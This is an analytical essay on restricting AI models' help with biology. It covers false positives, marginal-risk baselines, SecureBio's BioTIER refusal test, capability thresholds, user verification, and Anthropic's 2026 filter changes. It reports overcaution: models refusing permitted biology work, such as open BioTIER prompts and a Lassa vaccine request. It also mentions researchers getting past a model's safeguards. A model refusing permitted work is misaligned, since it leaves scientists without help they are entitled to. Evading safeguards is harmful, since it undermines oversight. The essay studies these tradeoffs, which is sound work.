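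Restrictions may burden small laboratories and poorer countries disproportionately. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes answering the Nigerian government's call for a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease found in West Africa. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese system DeepSeek for help. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped much more, and the researcher now has vaccine components ready to evaluate.

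This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how often such blocks happen or whether the vaccine will work. The researcher supports biological safeguards in general. The worry is that developers' rules affect people worldwide, and scientists who study diseases endemic in poor countries may lose help with the work their own populations need. Adding up costs and benefits across the world would not show this, because a restriction could satisfy the inequality even if most of its benefits went to rich countries and many of its costs fell on people at risk of Lassa fever.

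The researcher also asks what a safeguard achieves if another system will answer the question. An unrestricted alternative makes the safeguard less useful, but it also means the safeguard does less harm to people like this researcher, who lost some time but still got help. The balance depends on who can switch more easily. A hospital that may use only approved software might have to use the restricted model, while an attacker has no such rule.

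### Compared with what?

How much harm a restriction prevents depends on what an attacker could do without the restricted model. AI companies usually frame this as marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline situation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with older safety fields, where analysts estimate how likely and how severe a harm is before and after precautions. It also finds that AI developers use inconsistent baselines.

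The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of added risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% in a world with the internet but no modern AI, 0.9% once rival companies' models are available, and 1.0% once a new model without safeguards is added. The risk with the new model is 0.9 percentage points higher than with no modern AI, but only 0.1 points higher than with rival models alone. Both calculations are correct, and a company could honestly report either.

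Comparing a model with "the internet" no longer automatically excludes AI, because search results now include AI summaries. Scale AI and SecureBio had to tell their comparison group to avoid them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some company thresholds use the online resources of a particular year as the baseline, while others use whatever research and tools are currently available. If those tools include AI, the second kind of threshold becomes more permissive as AI improves.

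*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that marginal risk is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger, but says that companies should express the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper also notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes competitors' AI systems, or even the company's own earlier ones.

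The most disputed baseline is a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies referred to this baseline in their safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, for example, said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival.

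Such clauses have a sensible rationale, since a filter still burdens legitimate users when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum makes a related point about fixed historical baselines, which are clear and consistent but could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply the argument reliably. Companies have trouble judging their own models' abilities and even more trouble judging a rival's, and rivals may keep some of their safeguards secret. Even if a company judges correctly, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely.

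The larger worry is that if every company reasons this way, the least careful one could set the standard for the rest. Alternatively, each company might add a small risk that looks acceptable by itself. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every new model could then appear safe while the combined risk became unacceptable. In the invented example, nine companies that each added 0.1 percentage points would raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1.0%, and none would have reported a large increase.

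*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to marginal-risk arguments on moral grounds. It argues that if one laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic through poor security, that laboratory's conduct is not made acceptable by another laboratory being equally careless. The post accepts that considering marginal risk is sometimes useful, but says there are good reasons why people don't usually excuse endangering others in this way.

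Much of this dispute can be resolved by choosing the baseline to suit the decision. A company assessing whether its own filter helps must include rival models in the baseline, because attackers can use them. A government judging whether AI as a whole has made the world too dangerous should instead compare today's risk with the risk before modern AI, because rival models are part of the danger it is assessing.

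The gap between these answers is also an argument for common rules. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and 80% of the attackers whom one company blocks would get the same help from the other. The first company's filter then prevents only a fifth of the harm it appears to stop. If both companies had filters, attackers would have no obvious alternative, and each filter would prevent much more. Google DeepMind states in its policy that some safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted similar ones. Common rules would also leave legitimate users with fewer alternatives, so false positives would do more harm.

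### More biology also means more accidents

The inequality counts legitimate use only as a benefit, but some well-meant research also causes harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, argues that people discussing AI and biology have concentrated on deliberate misuse and given too little attention to accidents. AI is likely to speed up biological work, bring more people into it and make experiments more ambitious. Most of this work will do good, but if the chance of an accident in each experiment stays the same, twice as many experiments will cause twice as many accidents on average. Newcomers may also be less careful than experienced laboratories.

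GovAI is particularly concerned about hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that work with dangerous materials and are only partly covered by the usual safety systems. A system that looks for malicious users may miss them because their intentions are harmless or at least ambiguous. Accidents are frequent and usually do much less damage than a deliberate attack could. Still, the forecasters' estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic include accidental releases as well as attacks, which is another reason not to treat the whole 0.3% as the risk of terrorism.

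Accidents reduce the net value of legitimate use, especially in work with dangerous pathogens, which makes a restriction somewhat easier to justify. But restriction isn't necessarily the best remedy, because training and physical containment reduce the danger without stopping the research. Refusing to answer a beginner's question might even make an accident more likely if the beginner goes ahead anyway.

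GovAI proposes that people who want access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities should have to show that they meet biosafety standards. It also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI, and containment rules for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review. Insurers and funders, it says, should consider biosafety too. These measures would also help against some attackers by making unregistered work easier to notice.

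The proposal to tie access to biosafety standards could worsen the inequality that the Lassa researcher describes. A large pharmaceutical company can easily provide a safety certificate, while a small university laboratory may have no one to issue it. But GovAI is partly concerned about under-resourced laboratories, so exempting them would defeat much of the proposal's purpose. Paying for their training and equipment would address both problems, but that expense should be counted as a cost of the restriction.

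## How can dangerous biology be separated from ordinary biology?

How much legitimate work a biology restriction blocks depends on how its designers define dangerous biology. The simplest way is to define it by subject, so that any question about viruses or toxins counts as risky. Designers who do this would restrict a student revising for an exam as much as someone planning an attack, even though only a tiny fraction of the knowledge in tens of millions of published biomedical articles could help anyone cause a catastrophe.

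A more precise boundary has to account for dual-use requests. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need the answer, but it could also help someone with harmful aims. Users can explain their purpose, but the model cannot check the explanation. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) points out that the users in Anthropic's five cases hid even their countries.

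Researchers have proposed sorting requests by their content, sorting AI systems by what they can do, and sorting users by who they are.

### Sorting by content

In July 2026 SecureBio published a test of how well AI models separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and entered the set only if reviewers agreed on it. The prompts fall into three tiers.

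| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Verified scientists under the oversight of an institution |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Ten of the open tier's 24 themes cover general or widely known facts about risky subjects, such as virology and the history of biological weapons, so a model that reacts to alarming words will wrongly refuse to discuss some of them.

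Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. The models had no information about who was asking, so the correct behaviour was to refuse the 398 prompts in the first two tiers and answer the 144 in the third. Three other AI models judged whether each answer contained the requested content.

The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the restricted prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it also answered only 76.3% of the open prompts, the lowest share of any model. Most models answered more than 98% of the open prompts, many of them because they rarely refused any prompt. The most cautious model with published weights refused 47.1% of the restricted prompts. Only 10 of the 398 restricted prompts were reliably refused by all 52 models, so developers evidently don't agree on what is too dangerous to answer.

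A second round of tests suggests that the tradeoff between safety and usefulness in these scores is not fixed. When Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July, it refused 73.5% of the restricted prompts, up from 45.5% some weeks earlier, and still answered almost exactly as many of the open ones. Better filters can apparently stop more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones, at least for a model that starts with a low refusal rate.

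The most cautious models made most of their mistakes on open prompts close to the boundary. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. These mistakes probably affect students, teachers and journalists, who ask general questions about dangerous subjects, and scientists in neighbouring fields. They have less effect on people working on biology unrelated to disease.

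Developers keep adjusting their filters after a model's release, so a boundary based on content can also move without notice. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two large changes within about a month.

| Model and date | Restricted prompts refused | Open prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
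| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97% to 99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 97% to 99% |

In one week, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering roughly 54 of the 144 open prompts to roughly 82, with almost no change in its refusals of dangerous ones. It still refused more than two in five requests that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to make. xAI's Grok 4.7 became more permissive with dangerous requests but only slightly more useful. SecureBio attributes both changes to the safeguards around the models, because the number of requests blocked before reaching an ordinary answer had changed. A safety report published at launch may therefore describe safeguards that no longer exist a few weeks later.

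BioTIER scores measure how closely a model agrees with SecureBio's reviewers. Other experts might put some prompts in a different tier, and the reviewers had to use judgement in borderline cases. The test records only whether a model gave the substance of an answer, so a wrong answer to a dangerous question counts the same as an accurate one. The scores therefore set an upper limit on how much restricted information a model gives out, but they do not measure how much uplift it provides. Each test consisted of one question, whereas a real project would involve long conversations.

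A more basic problem is that sorting prompts by content can identify middle-tier material but not who should have it. A model that knows nothing about its users gets full marks for refusing all 149 prompts in that tier, even when the person asking is a virologist with good reason to know.

### Sorting by capability

A developer can also assess a model's abilities before anyone makes a request. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that evaluators should test models before release for abilities that could lead to an epidemic in people, animals or plants.

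Pannu and colleagues propose looking for risky abilities, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, whichever organism is involved. Biosecurity usually relies instead on lists of dangerous organisms. A list is clear and easy to follow, and it works well for controlling who may hold a sample of a particular virus. It works less well for AI, because modern biotechnology often combines parts of different organisms, and an AI system might help someone create a threat that appears on no list. A list may also make officials less alert to anything outside it.

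US policy on dual-use research already names categories of worrying experiments, including work that would make an agent more harmful or more transmissible, or bring back an extinct one. Pannu and colleagues started from these categories and matched each with AI capabilities that might emerge. When they wrote, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the capabilities on their list, so a limit on proven capabilities only would have affected very little research.

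The case for concentrating on epidemics rests partly on contagion and partly on the drawbacks of broader testing and restrictions. The same team made an earlier version of the argument in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which called it infeasible to test a model for every biological accident or crime to which it might contribute. It argued that even if evaluators could do so, the resulting restrictions would sacrifice too much knowledge and weaken preparation for epidemics. The team wanted "a scalpel rather than an ax". The 2025 paper is slightly less strict and says that other capabilities also deserve assessment, after the most dangerous ones.

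This narrow focus would spare most biologists, but it leaves some people less protected. Hersman and Nelson's complaint about neglected weapons applies here, since someone who used AI to make a toxin might kill hundreds of people without triggering any restriction aimed at epidemics. The expected-harm calculation supports accepting that risk if testing and restriction are burdensome, but it doesn't justify ignoring easy safeguards against smaller attacks.

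Testing for a capability achieves little unless someone has decided how to respond to the result. Pannu and colleagues want developers to set thresholds in advance and link each one to a response, such as removing data from training or limiting access. This idea also had strong support at workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, where participants wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable indicators.

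Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) develop this into an "if-then" scheme in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report published in December. The report identifies hazardous capabilities of biological design tools, sets risk thresholds for them, and links them to policy responses, including preparations that policymakers can make before a tool becomes dangerous. According to Berke and colleagues, no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and current rules do not allow a response to a new hazard in near real time.

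Suppose, for example, that experts agree on a test of design tools, scored out of 100. If any tool scores above 40, the government writes rules for vetting users and pays for the staff to apply them. If a tool scores above 60, its developer must limit it to vetted users. Scientists keep open access to weaker tools, and the government can set up vetting before a dangerous tool appears. The scheme also depends less on predicting when an ability will arrive, which is useful because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were years too late in their forecast about the virology test.

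It is hard to find a test good enough to trigger a restriction. In 2024, one of Anthropic's thresholds for consulting experts was that a model raised non-experts' accuracy on advanced weapons-related questions by more than 25% compared with using Google alone. Later trials found that AI helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. A threshold based on written answers could therefore trigger restrictions well before a model gives a beginner much practical help. A threshold based on completed laboratory work might trigger them too late, since such trials take months. Chan and colleagues list the lack of standard capability thresholds among the current gaps in oversight.

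Biological design tools raise a further problem because they are hard to test safely. Often the only sure way to find out whether a tool's design works is to make it, and testing a dangerous design could cause an accident. The US government has asked researchers to develop harmless substitute tasks. A substitute is useful only if success at it predicts success at the dangerous task, which is hard to confirm without attempting it.

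Mistakes in judging a model's capabilities affect all its users at once. If evaluators miss a dangerous ability, every user gets it, including any attackers. If they overestimate the danger, every scientist who uses the model loses access or has to ask for it. A content filter usually makes smaller mistakes, each affecting one request. A capability threshold can establish that a model needs limits in virology, but the developer still has to decide which questions to refuse, and from whom.

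### Sorting by user

Wybitul's 2025 proposal is to check users as well as text. A developer and outside experts divide sensitive material into categories and choose a check for each. Basic knowledge needs no check. Protocols for gene editing might require proof of identity, and more sensitive material on viruses might require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, the system classifies it and compares the category with the checks the user has passed. It either gives the answer or explains which check the user must pass. If the classifier is unsure, the system can write an answer, keep a fuller record and put the answer through a further safety review before the user sees it.

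Wybitul proposed this design but presented no experiment showing that a classifier could reliably sort answers into such categories. The main argument is still strong. If a developer requires a check only for requests it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing, because those who dislike the check get the refusal they would have had anyway and the others gain access. Wybitul adds that this need not reduce safety if the check deters nearly all attackers. The argument depends heavily on this condition, because every attacker who passes will get answers that a plain refusal would have withheld.

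Using checks to stop harmful requests that models now answer is more burdensome, because people who had unrestricted access will have to identify themselves. Wybitul estimates the worst case from data on how people use Claude. A crude system that demanded a check for every query related to pathogens would affect 0.85% of all queries. The effect on most users would be negligible, but a virologist might face the check in almost every conversation, so an average across all users is a poor measure of the burden on the people most affected.

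In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue for user checks in biology. Software can recognise a design that resembles a known pathogen, but nobody can reliably predict whether an unfamiliar sequence would be harmful. They conclude that the person is easier to judge than the design, and they borrow their method from banks, which must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions.

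Under their plan, scientists apply through a university, hospital, company or government laboratory that already supervises their work, and the institution vouches for them. The AI tool's provider decides which institutions to trust, screens the tool's output and watches for activity that does not fit the user's stated purpose. A user designing influenza vaccines will produce sequences that resemble parts of the virus, and a reviewer can quickly confirm that this is expected. The same output from someone who claimed to study mitochondria would lead to a closer review. People decide whether to suspend an account, because the automatic signals are too unreliable.

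US law already divides responsibility for dangerous pathogens in a similar way. The government decides which organisms to regulate and who may never handle them, while registered laboratories control day-to-day access. AI companies' programmes for vetted scientists apply some of the same ideas.

Carter and Butchello (2026) propose more thorough checks for riskier tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington. They also propose less thorough checks when people use a tool on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them, than when people download the whole model.

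| Risk of the tool | Checks for use on the developer's servers | Checks for downloading the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | None | None |
| Low | None | Contact details and a relevant affiliation |
| Medium | Contact details and a relevant affiliation | Also firmer proof of identity and a link to the scientific community |
| High | Also firmer proof of identity and a link to the scientific community | Also documents for a specific project |

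The cost rises steeply down the table. Wybitul puts an automated identity check at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. But an identity document proves only a name, so to confirm that someone has a good reason to use a high-risk tool, staff may have to arrange a video call, read grant documents or telephone a colleague. A large AI company can afford this, but Carter and Butchello warn that many biological tools come from academic groups with little money and high staff turnover, which may struggle to keep even a simple registration system running.

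### Who passes the checks

User checks are weakest against people who are what they claim to be. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher linked to the anthrax letters, would probably have passed any check of his employer, publications and training. Feldman and colleagues accept that no access system can fully prevent misuse by insiders, and that a determined government could set up a respectable-looking institution as a front. They expect access systems to help most against people acting alone. Marshall and colleagues add that users may share their login details, and that confirming someone's identity does not reveal their intentions.

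Long-term monitoring gives some protection against insiders, but it makes the privacy problem worse. A company that verifies its users can link each sensitive question to a real name. A leak could expose a scientist's unpublished ideas, and a government might demand the records. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and ways to analyse use without exposing individual conversations. Those methods help with studying general patterns but are less suited to investigating one suspicious user, because someone has to read what that user wrote.

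The checks also exclude some honest people. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A biosafety certificate that is routine in one country may not exist in another. The hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories that GovAI worries about would have trouble too. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who face such obstacles, and one expert whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted a person rather than an automated system to make these judgements. Both remedies would help, but they would add to costs that small developers already struggle to meet.

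Feldman and colleagues are less troubled by this. They see little reason for anyone outside an institution to use tools that could design a pandemic agent, and they would let institutions sponsor independent researchers. This is reasonable for a handful of very dangerous tools, but it is a poor rule for a general chatbot, which people without any affiliation use to understand an illness or finish a biology degree. They also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, when it may only mean that the person has no contacts there.

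Companies would also share lists of banned users, so that someone expelled from one tool could not move to another. But a wrong decision by one company could then shut an innocent scientist out of the whole field. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to whoever runs the system. I would require a right of appeal for any shared list, because the person affected would have nowhere else to go.

### Using the three together

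In practice the methods depend on one another. A capability test can show which models need limits, a content filter can find the sensitive requests, and a user check can determine who gets an answer. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, plans a similar combination for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a shared platform of data and AI tools. CEPI will sort the platform's contents by potential for misuse and require stricter verification for the riskier ones.

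Suppose the earlier example, in which a classifier screens a million biology requests, also had a user check. Suppose too that nine in ten of the wrongly flagged requests come from scientists who can pass the check, and that one of the ten malicious requests comes from an insider who can also pass it.

| | Classifier alone | Classifier and user check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
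| Malicious requests stopped, out of 10 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

On these invented numbers, the check removes 90% of the false positives and lets through about 10% of the malicious requests that the classifier would have stopped. That looks like an excellent trade, though the remaining 1,000 false positives fall almost entirely on people without a recognised institution, who have the least influence over the rules and may be easy for a company to overlook.

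Some malicious requests are also more dangerous than others. The skilled attackers who most worry many biosecurity experts are the most likely to have credentials. If the one insider accounts for half of the expected harm, admitting verified users removes about half of the protection, not a tenth. A user check is therefore a good way to reopen ordinary and moderately sensitive biology to scientists, but a much weaker reason to release the most dangerous material. For this reason, Marshall and colleagues would keep their highest tier closed even to verified researchers, except those who test the safeguards.

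## What happened when companies limited biology on their strongest models?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model. Over the next six months it narrowed that restriction, let vetted scientists use the model with looser safeguards, and then paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI instead built a separate model for life scientists.

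### The June launch

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was no longer relying on such a narrow block because well-resourced attackers might want help with very risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

The new filter covered most of biology and chemistry. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which Opus 5 had replaced by August. The filter was crude partly because Anthropic moved quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought this class of model too disruptive for the public.

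In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This is the closest thing to a false-positive estimate from the launch, but it covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model as well as biology, and it doesn't separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. It also depends on what people use the model for. If 30 of every 1,000 sessions involve biology, the filter could interrupt all 30 and 97% of sessions would still have no fallback, assuming nothing else set off a filter.

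pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers as soon as they learned that Anthropic would send questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier model instead of Fable 5. The restriction was more awkward because Anthropic had been promoting Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

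Anthropic's own description of its later changes is stronger evidence for the complaint than a joke. It promised to divert certain questions less often, including questions about the meaning of laboratory results, possible causes of symptoms, and the biology that students need to know. Very few of these could help anyone make a weapon.

Fable 5 then became temporarily unavailable because of the US export controls. According to DIGIT, the restrictions came after Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same ones. The dispute was about cybersecurity, but biologists lost access to the model too. A company can set separate limits for each subject, but when one model serves every subject, a failure in one can cut off access for the others.

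### The August rewrite

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. The filter is a classifier that follows written rules about which content to flag and which to allow, which the company calls a constitution. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training examples, retrained the classifier on them and tested the result.

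Anthropic explains the change by placing biology requests on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Dual-use research comes just before the harmful end. Next to it is a safety margin of requests that the classifier flags even though they are very probably harmless. At launch this margin extended a long way into ordinary biology, and in August Anthropic made it much smaller.

Designers can shrink such a margin by teaching the classifier to tell similar requests apart, which reduces false positives without letting more dangerous requests through. They can also shrink it by accepting more risk near the boundary. Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and the new version still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic did not say how often the classifier misses such content, or whether that rate had changed.

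Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful requests its classifier misses, which matters more than the fallback figure it did publish. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old classifier missed 1 in 100 harmful requests and the new one misses 3 in 100. The fallback rate would barely change as a result, because harmful requests are such a small part of all traffic. Users would see the same drop in fallbacks, but three times as many harmful requests would reach the stronger model.

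Anthropic has also used the 85% figure for two different reductions in fallbacks. In August it said its tests showed about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its 1 September announcement of the next version, gives 85% as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 70 of every 100 original fallbacks concerned elementary questions and 30 concerned professional research, cutting only the first group by 85% would reduce the total by only about 60%.

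Both statements can be true if nearly all the original fallbacks came from elementary questions, which is plausible because a general chatbot has far more patients and students than virologists among its users. In that case, the 85% figure is of almost no use to a professional biologist. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* shortened the claim to 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, which a molecular biologist could easily misread as good news.

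Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and in September it said that questions about research and development in the life sciences would continue to go to its Opus models. Doctors gained more help with clinical tasks. The new boundary was largely between learning or practising medicine and doing research. Vaccine researchers and designers of cancer drugs remained restricted, even though most of their work is harmless.

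Anthropic's restrictions were more specific in cybersecurity than in biology. From September, it let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them, and it expected its cybersecurity filters to intervene about 60% less often for users of its coding tool. Such a rule is possible because finding a weakness and writing an attack are separate tasks, whereas biology has fewer clean divisions.

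### The growing cost of a fallback

How much a false positive hurts a user depends on how much better Fable is than the model that answers instead. Anthropic publishes scores for several of its models on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks done on a computer. The November scores come from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Released | Score |
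|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, which answers flagged biology questions | By August 2026 | 29.0% |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 24.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 52.6% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 74.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 75.3% |

Opus 5 and the first Fable scored so closely that chance could explain the difference. On this measure, a scientist whose question was sent to Opus 5 instead of Fable in August lost little. By November the public model was far stronger, but flagged biology questions still went to Opus 5, which scored less than half as well. The switch to Opus 5 now takes much more away from a scientist whose question is flagged by mistake, but it also withholds more from an attacker.

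The test covers scientific tasks in general, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. The Fable scores also include some tasks that the safeguards had passed to Opus, so they reflect the safeguards' effect. Fable 5.2, the public version, scored only 0.7 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with different safeguards. Restricting a few subjects can evidently leave nearly all of a model's scientific ability available, which is the main reason to target a restriction.

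However, the safeguards sometimes interrupt work outside their intended subjects. In September Anthropic disclosed that they had intervened during a test of ordinary computer use, and that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on the affected tasks. Fable 5 lost marks for the same reason on a test of business workflows. Anthropic did not say which filters were responsible or how many tasks they affected, so these cases don't show how often such interruptions happen.

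Anthropic still sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5, even though it has released Opus 5.5. The reason may be that Opus 5.5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5.2 at protein design, so handing it a dangerous design question would prevent very little. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. As cheaper models catch up, a company has to keep an older model in service for restricted questions or restrict the cheaper models too. Anthropic seems to be doing both, since Opus 5.5 refused many of the open questions in SecureBio's autumn tests.

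Fallbacks also make research harder to repeat. Two scientists who enter the same question a month apart may get answers from different models because Anthropic adjusted the filter in between. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that serves life-science companies, advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat important analyses. Developers who connect their software directly to Claude also have to set up the fallback themselves.

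### Mythos and the Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic offered professional biologists Mythos, the version of each model with looser safeguards for vetted users. This version improves on the same day as the general model, so scientists do not have to wait for a company to build them a special one.

In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 first to cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. It said some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a biology programme "in the coming weeks". It planned to begin with a few people from various life-science organisations, some doing basic research and others developing treatments.

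Months later, Anthropic was still blocking life-science research tasks in its most capable model. It acknowledged this in *Claude accelerates protein design*, which presented work the company had done with a combination of Mythos and Opus models. It called an access programme for scientists one of its highest priorities. Until such a programme opened, most outside laboratories could read about the results but could not use the same tools to check or extend them.

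On 27 August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists for one year, with the larger allowance priced at $15 a month. This was useful for physicists and mathematicians, but biologists with these subscriptions still had to use an Opus model for restricted research because the offer did not loosen the safeguards.

By 1 September, twelve weeks after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which was then by invitation only. Anthropic had developed the programme with the US government, and at first only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The company was working with the government to add more American and foreign partners. Anthropic did not say in that announcement whether officials approve individual applicants, or what advice or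 information they provide.

Government involvement could improve vetting, because officials may know things about a front company or a weapons programme that no AI developer could discover. But it also makes a scientist's access depend partly on US policy, a serious drawback for researchers abroad. The researcher working on a Lassa fever vaccine for Nigeria, for instance, could not have used Mythos through a programme limited to US organisations, however good the researcher's credentials were.

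In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for verified scientists, but the programme it launched in September replaces them with looser ones "designed for professional research and development activities" and keeps all other safeguards in place. Loosening the safeguards rather than removing them is close to what Marshall and colleagues recommend.

The programme now covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, further evidence that biology limits have spread beyond the strongest model. By the release of version 5.2 in November, life-science researchers could apply without an invitation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the users as vetted organisations but does not list the countries where they can be based. The standard price starts at the same level as Fable's, so verification does not cost extra per use.

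Mythos users may give up some confidentiality, because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Anthropic is developing a system that would store the data with the customer instead. Until that is ready, some verified cybersecurity customers are exempt from retention, but the published exemption for Mythos 5.2 does not mention life scientists. A drug company might be reluctant to enter an unpublished molecule under those terms, even though Anthropic promised in June to log every time staff look at the data.

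Access to the strongest models is valuable for biology research. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had helped the company's protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. For Mythos 5.1, it asked two outside organisations to test designs for proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in developing many medicines. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. One target was a protein from Nipah virus, so the ability can help against outbreaks as well as in ordinary medicine.

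These results show what laboratories outside the programme are missing, but not how many medicines might be lost to a delay of several months. Most of the time and expense of drug development comes after researchers have found a protein that binds its target. Anthropic similarly notes of its protein work that many of the bottlenecks are in policy and operations.

### The pause in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the aim is to make sure safety and security measures keep up with development. Fable 5.2, released earlier that month, remained available.

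In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This separate delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, whereas the pause in releases concerns what customers might do with a finished model.

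In June, Anthropic launched a model with a crude filter that mainly inconvenienced biologists. In November, it held back a whole model instead, replacing a targeted restriction with a general one, at least for new models. Programmers, lawyers and historians will now have to wait along with the biologists.

One possible explanation is that determined users might get past even a filter that flags every question mentioning a virus. Stronger models also raise the harm from each failure. If a new model gave an attacker twice as much help, the filter would have to miss half as many harmful requests to keep the expected harm the same. At some point the company may be unable to make the filter reliable enough, however many harmless questions it blocks.

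Anthropic's misuse filters also cover cyberattacks, which are far more common than biological attacks, so the announcement is not a judgment on the biology filter in particular. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) likewise says the slower releases allow time for testing and for making the models harder for bad actors to misuse, without singling out biology.

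In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still argues that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. He believes the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. On that view, a pause in releases gives developers time to improve their filters and is no reason to abandon them. He also hopes other companies will copy one company's responsible practices, partly because employees and customers will prefer the more careful firm.

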